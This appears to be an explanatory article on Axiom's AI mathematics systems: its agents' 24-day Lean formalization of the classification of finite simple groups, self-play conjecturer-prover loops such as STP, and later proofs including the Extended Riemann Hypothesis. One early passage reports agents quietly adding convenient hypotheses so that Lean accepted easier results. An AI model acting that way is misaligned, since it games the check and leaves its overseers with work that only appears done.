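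Axiom began on October 1, 2026, according to 机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report. The staff drew up a plan with 108 milestones and about 380 tasks, and the first AI agents started claiming tasks the next day. Different agents broke theorems into parts, searched for existing results, wrote proofs and reviewed them.

The agents soon ran into a version of the misformalization problem. When asked to prove a theorem, an agent sometimes added a convenient hypothesis and proved the easier result, which Lean accepted. Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines that depended on such assumptions. By October 10 the agents had proved that the Monster is simple, but on October 13 dozens of them wrote plenty of proofs and completed only one milestone-level task. The staff then split the work into smaller tasks and required the agents to explain how each set of partial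 results would combine into the theorem they needed.

After 24 days the project had produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean. Axiom found many small mistakes in the literature, such as misprints and missing hypotheses, and 34 more notable deviations that it had to resolve. One was in a lemma equating two quantities, in a 1,221-page work by Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith. The agents found a group for which one of the quantities is 1 but would have to be 2 for the equation to hold. Changing the equation to an inequality repaired the lemma, but a later argument relied on the equation, so the team had to extend an earlier part of the proof to cover the affected cases.

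The most serious problem was in John Walter's 1986 proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which classifies the groups that are unbalanced. Cook (2026) defines this term in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*. For a group G, O(G) is the largest normal subgroup with an odd number of elements. A subgroup is a smaller group inside G, and it is normal if G can be divided by it to give another group. An involution is an element t that isn't the identity but gives the identity when applied twice, like a half-turn. The elements that commute with t form its centralizer, C(t). G is unbalanced if, for some involution t, O(C(t)) is not contained in O(G).

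Walter assumed that a certain operation, applied to groups in a particular family, always gives simple groups in the same family. The agents found that it can lead from the group PSL₂(49) to PSL₂(7), which is outside the family. The theorem is still true, as Cook stresses, but Walter's proof had a gap. Axiom consulted Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two experts on the classification, and the key idea for a different argument came from a theory that Solomon had developed in 1976. The agents then formulated and proved a new result, "Preservation of simple tops", which completed the argument. Axiom's mathematicians later found a shorter argument that doesn't need this result.

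People wrote the original proof, planned the project, rescued it when it stalled and advised on the hardest repair. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, the project page by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, credits 31 contributors, with Hong as principal investigator. The agents also built on Mathlib and other Lean projects, one of which provided about 1.2 million lines. AxiomProver coordinated a changing mix of models, but Axiom has not disclosed which ones, so outsiders can't tell how much of the success came from its own training and how much from other companies' models.

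Outside experts are more cautious about the statement than about the proof. Xena says the statement's meaning depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the sporadic groups (the 26 exceptions), and reports no known claim that anyone has checked them carefully. According to Xena, the best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom proved the theorem. This is good evidence that no faulty definition left a real simple group off the list, because the theorem would then be false and could not have been proved. But the theorem would still be true if a faulty definition had let extra groups on, because it states only that every finite simple group is on the list.

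### Whether the code is useful

At ten tokens a line, the classification comes to about 430 million tokens, more than 40 times Hong's estimate of all the Lean in existence a year earlier. It is unclear whether anyone will build on it. Ten days before the classification was released, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) argued in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that formal proofs are worth little if nobody uses them. Their main example was an AI-written formalization of sphere-packing results. The mathematicians already working on the project tried to clean up the code but found it easier to start again, still with help from AI. Avigad and colleagues also expected the 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem to have little lasting value, since nobody seriously doubted the theorem.

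The classification partly escapes this criticism, because formalizing it exposed gaps in published proofs. The list of corrections will be useful to group theorists even if they never import the code. The code looks less promising as a library. Testa (2026) argued in a March talk, *Maintaining a Large Formalization Project 2*, that a sustainable route to the classification would need short proofs and carefully chosen lemmas, and that choosing them was still more of an art than an automated process. Agents under pressure to finish one theorem in 24 days had little reason to make those choices carefully.

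Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* (2026) draws a similar distinction between the classification, which is organized around one theorem, and a library designed for reuse. The Stacks Project is a reference work on algebraic geometry of about 7,500 pages, and Axiom's version has some 16 million lines. That is around 2,100 lines a page, compared with 2,900 for the classification, so the reusable code isn't much more compact. A better test of reusability is whether mathematicians outside Axiom start to build on it. In Tau Ceti, a public library that the classification also relied on, people direct and review the plans to make reuse more likely, while AI systems write all the code.

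Code that makes a poor library can still be good training data. A model could learn from the classification how to carry an argument through thousands of lemmas, which it can't learn from competition problems. But it could also pick up the agents' long-winded style, and it would practice only one narrow area of algebra. The Stacks Project is less than half the size but may be a better source for autoformalization, because every Lean declaration in it has a tag linking it to the corresponding passage in the original text. If the translations are faithful, they provide thousands of matched examples of prose and Lean, which models lacked when Hong described the problem.

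However, this data may not give Axiom much of an advantage, because rival labs can also download the classification from GitHub and train on it.

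## Whether the system can set its own problems and improve

A system that could invent good problems for itself would depend less on data its rivals can also download. Hong told Turing Post that the conjecturer and the prover would form "a self-improving loop". The conjecturer would use the prover's successes and failures on one batch of problems to choose the next batch.

In its launch essay, Axiom compared the goal to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players after training partly on games against itself. But self-play is easier in Go than in mathematics, because the rules determine who has won and a copy of the program is always an opponent of about the right strength. In mathematics, a conjecturer rewarded whenever the prover failed could keep posing false statements, and one rewarded whenever the prover succeeded could keep posing sums like 1 + 1 = 2.

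### The precedents

Hong said her "eureka moment" was the paper on AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system from 2024 that solved Olympiad geometry problems after training on computer-generated problems. Its developers started with random diagrams and ran a program that deduced as many facts as it could about each one. Suppose a diagram contains a triangle ABC with AB = AC, the midpoint D of BC, and a dozen unrelated points. The program might deduce that AD is perpendicular to BC. Tracing the deduction backwards shows that it used only A, B, C and D, so the system drops the other points and keeps the resulting problem and its proof.

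Problems made this way are always true, because the proof comes first. The method works because a program can deduce much of Euclidean geometry mechanically. Most of mathematics has no comparable program, so a conjecturer usually has to propose a statement before anyone knows whether it is true.

Dong and Ma (2025) built a conjecturer of this kind at Stanford. In their Self-play Theorem Prover (*STP*), one language model both writes conjectures and tries to prove them. The model receives a theorem, its proof and one lemma from the proof, and writes a related statement in Lean. It makes 32 attempts to prove each conjecture and each unproved statement in LeanWorkbook, a collection of about 89,000 mostly high-school-level statements translated from prose.

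The conjecturer then trains only on conjectures that the prover proved at least once, but in no more than a quarter of its attempts. Three further rules keep the conjectures from becoming irrelevant, contrived or repetitive:

- The proof has to use the lemma that the conjecturer received.
- A filter removes the fifth of the conjectures with the shortest proofs relative to the length of the statement, which discourages needlessly complicated statements.
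- The remaining conjectures get weights that make their mix of topics resemble that of the unproved LeanWorkbook statements. Without this, the model might end up writing about a single topic.

### Which problems teach the prover most

One of Dong and Ma's examples starts from the theorem that 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² when x is between 0 and 1. Suppose the conjecturer proposes three variations, each for the same range of x and every whole number n ≥ 1, and the prover attempts each one 16 times. STP generated the conjecture in the middle row, but the other two and all the scores are made up.

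| Conjecture | Proofs in 16 attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + x ≤ (1 + x)² | 16 | 100% |
| 1 + xⁿ ≤ (1 + x)²ⁿ | 2 | 12.5% |
| (1 + x)ⁿ ≤ 1 + (2ⁿ − 1)x | 0 | 0% |

Training on the 16 proofs of 1 + x ≤ (1 + x)² would barely improve the prover, since it already succeeds every time. STP would discard them, because its prover trains only on statements it proves less than half the time. The two proofs of 1 + xⁿ ≤ (1 + x)²ⁿ are much more useful because they contain steps the prover rarely finds, and training on them makes those steps more likely. The prover's success rate on this conjecture is also in the conjecturer's target range, so if the conjecture passes the other rules, STP will train the conjecturer to write more like it.

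The prover scored zero on (1 + x)ⁿ ≤ 1 + (2ⁿ − 1)x, so it has no proof to learn from, and the score doesn't show why it failed. This conjecture is true and has a short proof by induction. If the conjecturer had written 2ⁿ − 2 instead of 2ⁿ − 1, the statement would have been false, because at x = 1 it would become 2ⁿ ≤ 2ⁿ − 1, and the prover would still have scored zero. Hong conceded to Turing Post that when a loop gets nowhere, researchers find it hard to tell whether the prover or the conjecture is to blame.

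Making more attempts helps only up to a point. If the prover can prove a true conjecture once in 100 tries, all 16 attempts will still fail about 85% of the time. With 320 attempts the figure falls to about 4%, but this takes 20 times the compute, and no number of failures can show that a statement is false. It is often better to look for a counterexample or try to prove the negation, as DeepSeek-Prover does. Testing x = 1 would immediately expose the false version above, although both methods can fail on harder statements.

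When a system fails to prove a statement, the statement itself is often unprovable. Dong and Ma examined 20 LeanWorkbook statements that STP had failed to prove and judged 13 of them unprovable, for instance because the original problem left out an assumption.

### How much the conjecturer helped

After 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million attempted proofs, STP had proved 28.5% of the statements in LeanWorkbook. The previous best was 13.2%, but that score came from a different system built on a different model, so the difference doesn't show how much the conjecturer contributed.

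Dong and Ma's experiments in Isabelle are a fairer test. They took partly trained versions of STP and continued training them with and without the conjecturer, using the same number of proof attempts per round. The versions with the conjecturer improved faster. At one point, only 131 of 2.5 million attempts at the remaining LeanWorkbook statements succeeded, so a prover without a conjecturer had almost nothing new to learn from. The prover could, however, prove at least 47% of the generated conjectures.

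The benefit was smaller on two outside benchmarks, where adding the proved conjectures to the final training data raised scores by about 2–3%. Dong and Ma wanted an algorithm that could improve indefinitely without more data, and this is modest progress towards it. STP still needed an existing theorem to start each conjecture and existing problems to steer its choice of topics. According to *LeanConjecturer* (2025), STP's conjectures tend to bunch around particular topics even with that steering, and its training can become unstable as the data changes. *Propose, Solve, Verify* carried the basic idea over to verified software, where a similar loop improved first-attempt success across three benchmarks.

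In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) worked out conditions under which such a loop keeps increasing the number of theorems the prover can prove. They treat theorems as points in a network and link two theorems if any prover would succeed about equally often on both. The conjecturer moves from a theorem to one of its neighbours. The number of provable theorems grows exponentially with the number of rounds if every finite set of theorems has enough links leading out of it and a prover trained on some theorems does well on similar ones.

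Exponential growth is less impressive if the new theorems are only longer and longer sums. Chen and Li therefore also count the theorems within a few links of something the prover can already prove. Two provers that can each prove six theorems can differ greatly on this count, because one prover's theorems may all be close together. Nobody knows whether real mathematics has enough links for the result to apply. There are probably enough links within one kind of inequality, but there may be few easy steps from inequalities to a field such as topology.

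### Whether a machine can pose interesting problems

A conjecture can be the right difficulty for training and still be dull. STP also conjectured that dividing xⁿ − 1 by x − 1 leaves a remainder of at most 1. This may be a reasonable exercise for a prover, but no mathematician would want to publish it. The remainder is always 0, which is essentially the theorem the conjecturer started from. Dong and Ma acknowledge that the conjecture is odd and its bound loose.

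Hong wants the system to go beyond exercises and build theories, which means introducing concepts that make later theorems easier to state and prove. Her example was Alexander Grothendieck, who rebuilt algebraic geometry around a new kind of object called a scheme. Rewarding a machine for an idea like that would be hard, because the value of a definition may take years to appear, but a loop like STP's scores each conjecture within a single round. Rewarding statements that later proofs cite would come closer, but it would probably favour minor, useful lemmas over deep ideas.

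Hong said the field was "totally lacking benchmarks" for research ability. She estimated that a problem at the level of a PhD qualifying exam would cost about $1,000 to prepare, around four times as much as an Olympiad problem. Even a large set of such problems would only test whether a system can solve what people give it.

Axiom's discovery team avoids the question of taste by choosing problems where a computer can score candidate solutions. If the goal is a graph with as many edges as possible and no cycle of length four, PatternBoost can count the edges and check for cycles. Axiom has since built Axplorer, an open-source tool based on PatternBoost, for mathematicians without a background in AI.

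The team's other main tool, Int2Int, trains models to translate problems directly into solutions. The team often builds the training examples backwards, choosing a solution first and then constructing a problem that it solves. The same method made AlphaGeometry's problems reliable. The team used it to find new Lyapunov functions, which show that a changing system, such as a swinging pendulum, stays stable. These tools can also suggest conjectures. For example, experiments on elliptic curves hinted at an unknown relation between successive coefficients, some odd and some even. But people have had to turn the tools' examples and hints into conjectures.

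### What people gave AxiomProver

AxiomProver has proved new research results, but people chose the problems. In early 2026 Dawei Chen told Ken Ono about a conjecture that he and Quentin Gendron needed to complete a study in geometry. It concerns an odd number k and a number n such that neither n nor n + 1 shares a factor with k. Count the pairs of whole numbers b₁ and b₂ that meet these conditions:

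- each is between 1 and (k − 1)/2
- their sum is at least (k + 1)/2
- b₂ and n × b₁ leave the same remainder when divided by k

The conjecture is that the count is odd exactly when (k + 1)/4, rounded down, is odd. With k = 7 and n = 1, b₁ and b₂ have to be equal, and the only pairs are (2, 2) and (3, 3). The count and (7 + 1)/4 are both 2, which is even.

In *Parity of k-differentials in genus zero and one*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave AxiomProver this statement without background or hints about methods. AxiomProver found the step that people had missed, which was to rewrite the problem using Jacobi symbols, a classical tool for studying remainders and squares. It also proved the central identity in Lean. The rest of the argument is only in prose because it relies on two standard lemmas that would have taken extra work to formalize. The human authors then wrote the paper without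 AI.

People supplied more of the problem for Fel's conjecture, though AxiomProver also did more of the formalization. The conjecture is about sets like the amounts you can pay with coins worth 3 and 5, which include every whole number except 1, 2, 4 and 7. It gives a formula connecting the missing amounts to the algebraic structure of the set. According to Axiom's *Proof of Concept* (2026), the staff provided the statement and all the definitions, and picked the problem partly because they expected Mathlib to support a proof. AxiomProver then wrote the Lean statement, came up with the intermediate lemmas and proved the whole conjecture without further help. People also supplied the statements of six conjectures for Axiom Math's *Reciprocals of Partition Polynomials*.

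Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that by May 2026, five leading journals had accepted papers containing AxiomProver's proofs, with the surrounding text written by people. Referees usually judge whether a result is interesting as well as correct, so these acceptances are good evidence that the theorems matter to mathematicians. But most of the credit for choosing interesting questions belongs to the people who asked them.

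A correct proof may also not be new. Latent Space's June 2026 interview with Hong paired a controversy over Erdős problems with "the Difficulty of Search". Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and the solution to one that looks open may be in an old paper that uses different terminology. Lean accepts a correct proof even if the result has been proved before. A knowledge base containing only Lean code wouldn't help much, because most old papers exist only in prose. The system has to search the ordinary literature well to tell whether a result is new.

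### The extended Riemann hypothesis

Axiom announced its most important research result on November 29, 2026, nine days after Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The original hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the primes are distributed. Mathematicians can enlarge the rational numbers by adding a number such as √2 or the imaginary unit i, and some primes then split into smaller factors. With i, for instance, 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i). Each enlarged system, called a number field, has its own version of the zeta function. The Extended Riemann Hypothesis says that the important zeros of all these functions lie on the same line as those of the original zeta function. Cook (2026), in *Progress toward proving the Extended Riemann Hypothesis*, places it at the third level of a hierarchy of generalizations.

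Axiom Math's *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (2026) proves this for two large families, the totally real fields and the CM fields. Adding √2 gives a totally real field, because both solutions of x² = 2 are real. Adding i gives a CM field, which is formed by adding a suitable imaginary square root to a totally real field. Adding the cube root of 2 gives neither, since the other two solutions of x³ = 2 aren't real.

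The proof extends Alpöge and Claude's method and assumes three published theorems. Lean has checked the argument from those theorems to the conclusion. Axiom has promised a version that also proves the three theorems in Lean, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Axiom宣布证明扩展黎曼假设，并找到广义拉马努金-彼得松猜想新证明路径* (2026).

The extended hypothesis was already a famous problem, so the proof is little evidence of what the conjecturer can do. It is better evidence that the knowledge base is growing. In October, *A quasi-Riemann hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions* (Thorner, 2026) had presented a weaker result for every number field, with proofs generated by AxiomProver. That result rules out zeros whose real part is greater than 1 − 1/6000, while the extended hypothesis rules out those with real part greater than 1/2. The November proof uses a stronger bound of 31/32 from Thorner and Dean Cureton.

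On the same day, Axiom also announced a new route to the generalized Ramanujan–Petersson conjecture, which Pierre Deligne had settled in the 1970s. The route used Axiom's earlier formalization of the Weil conjectures. The code for the two results runs to more than 1.3 million lines, according to 新智元's *仅隔9天，AI再破全实域广义黎曼猜想！00后华人带队再辟菲奖难题新路* (2026). Later work is building quickly on earlier work, as Hong predicted. But she credited her team with combining the earlier results and Alpöge's method, so the system isn't yet choosing its own direction.

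### What would show self-improvement

Axiom has shown that its system can translate statements into Lean, prove open conjectures and reuse earlier theorems. In the work on Fel's conjecture and on finite simple groups, the system also made conjectures on a small scale, proposing intermediate results and then proving them. Axiom's essay on its discovery team lists this among the conjecturer's jobs. It is easier than posing problems from scratch, because an intermediate result is worth proposing if it helps to prove the target theorem.

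The research results don't show the larger loop Hong described, in which the conjecturer sets the agenda and both models improve as a result. A series of better and better theorems wouldn't be enough to show it either, because AxiomProver uses a changing mix of models, and replacing one with a better model could look just like self-improvement.

Axiom could test whether the loop works by fixing the underlying model and supplying no new human problems. After each round, it would test the prover on the same hidden problems with the same number of attempts. It would also train a second copy on a fixed set of human problems, using the same computing power. If the copy with the conjecturer outperformed the second and kept improving for many rounds, especially on problems unlike those it started from, the loop would be working. If it levelled off after a few rounds, the conjecturer would probably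 be producing only variations on what the prover already knew.

Testing whether the conjectures are interesting would require human judgment. Researchers could mix the system's conjectures with some from recent papers, hide where each came from, and ask specialists which ones they would want to work on. They could also wait a few years and count how many mathematicians outside Axiom had used the resulting theorems.
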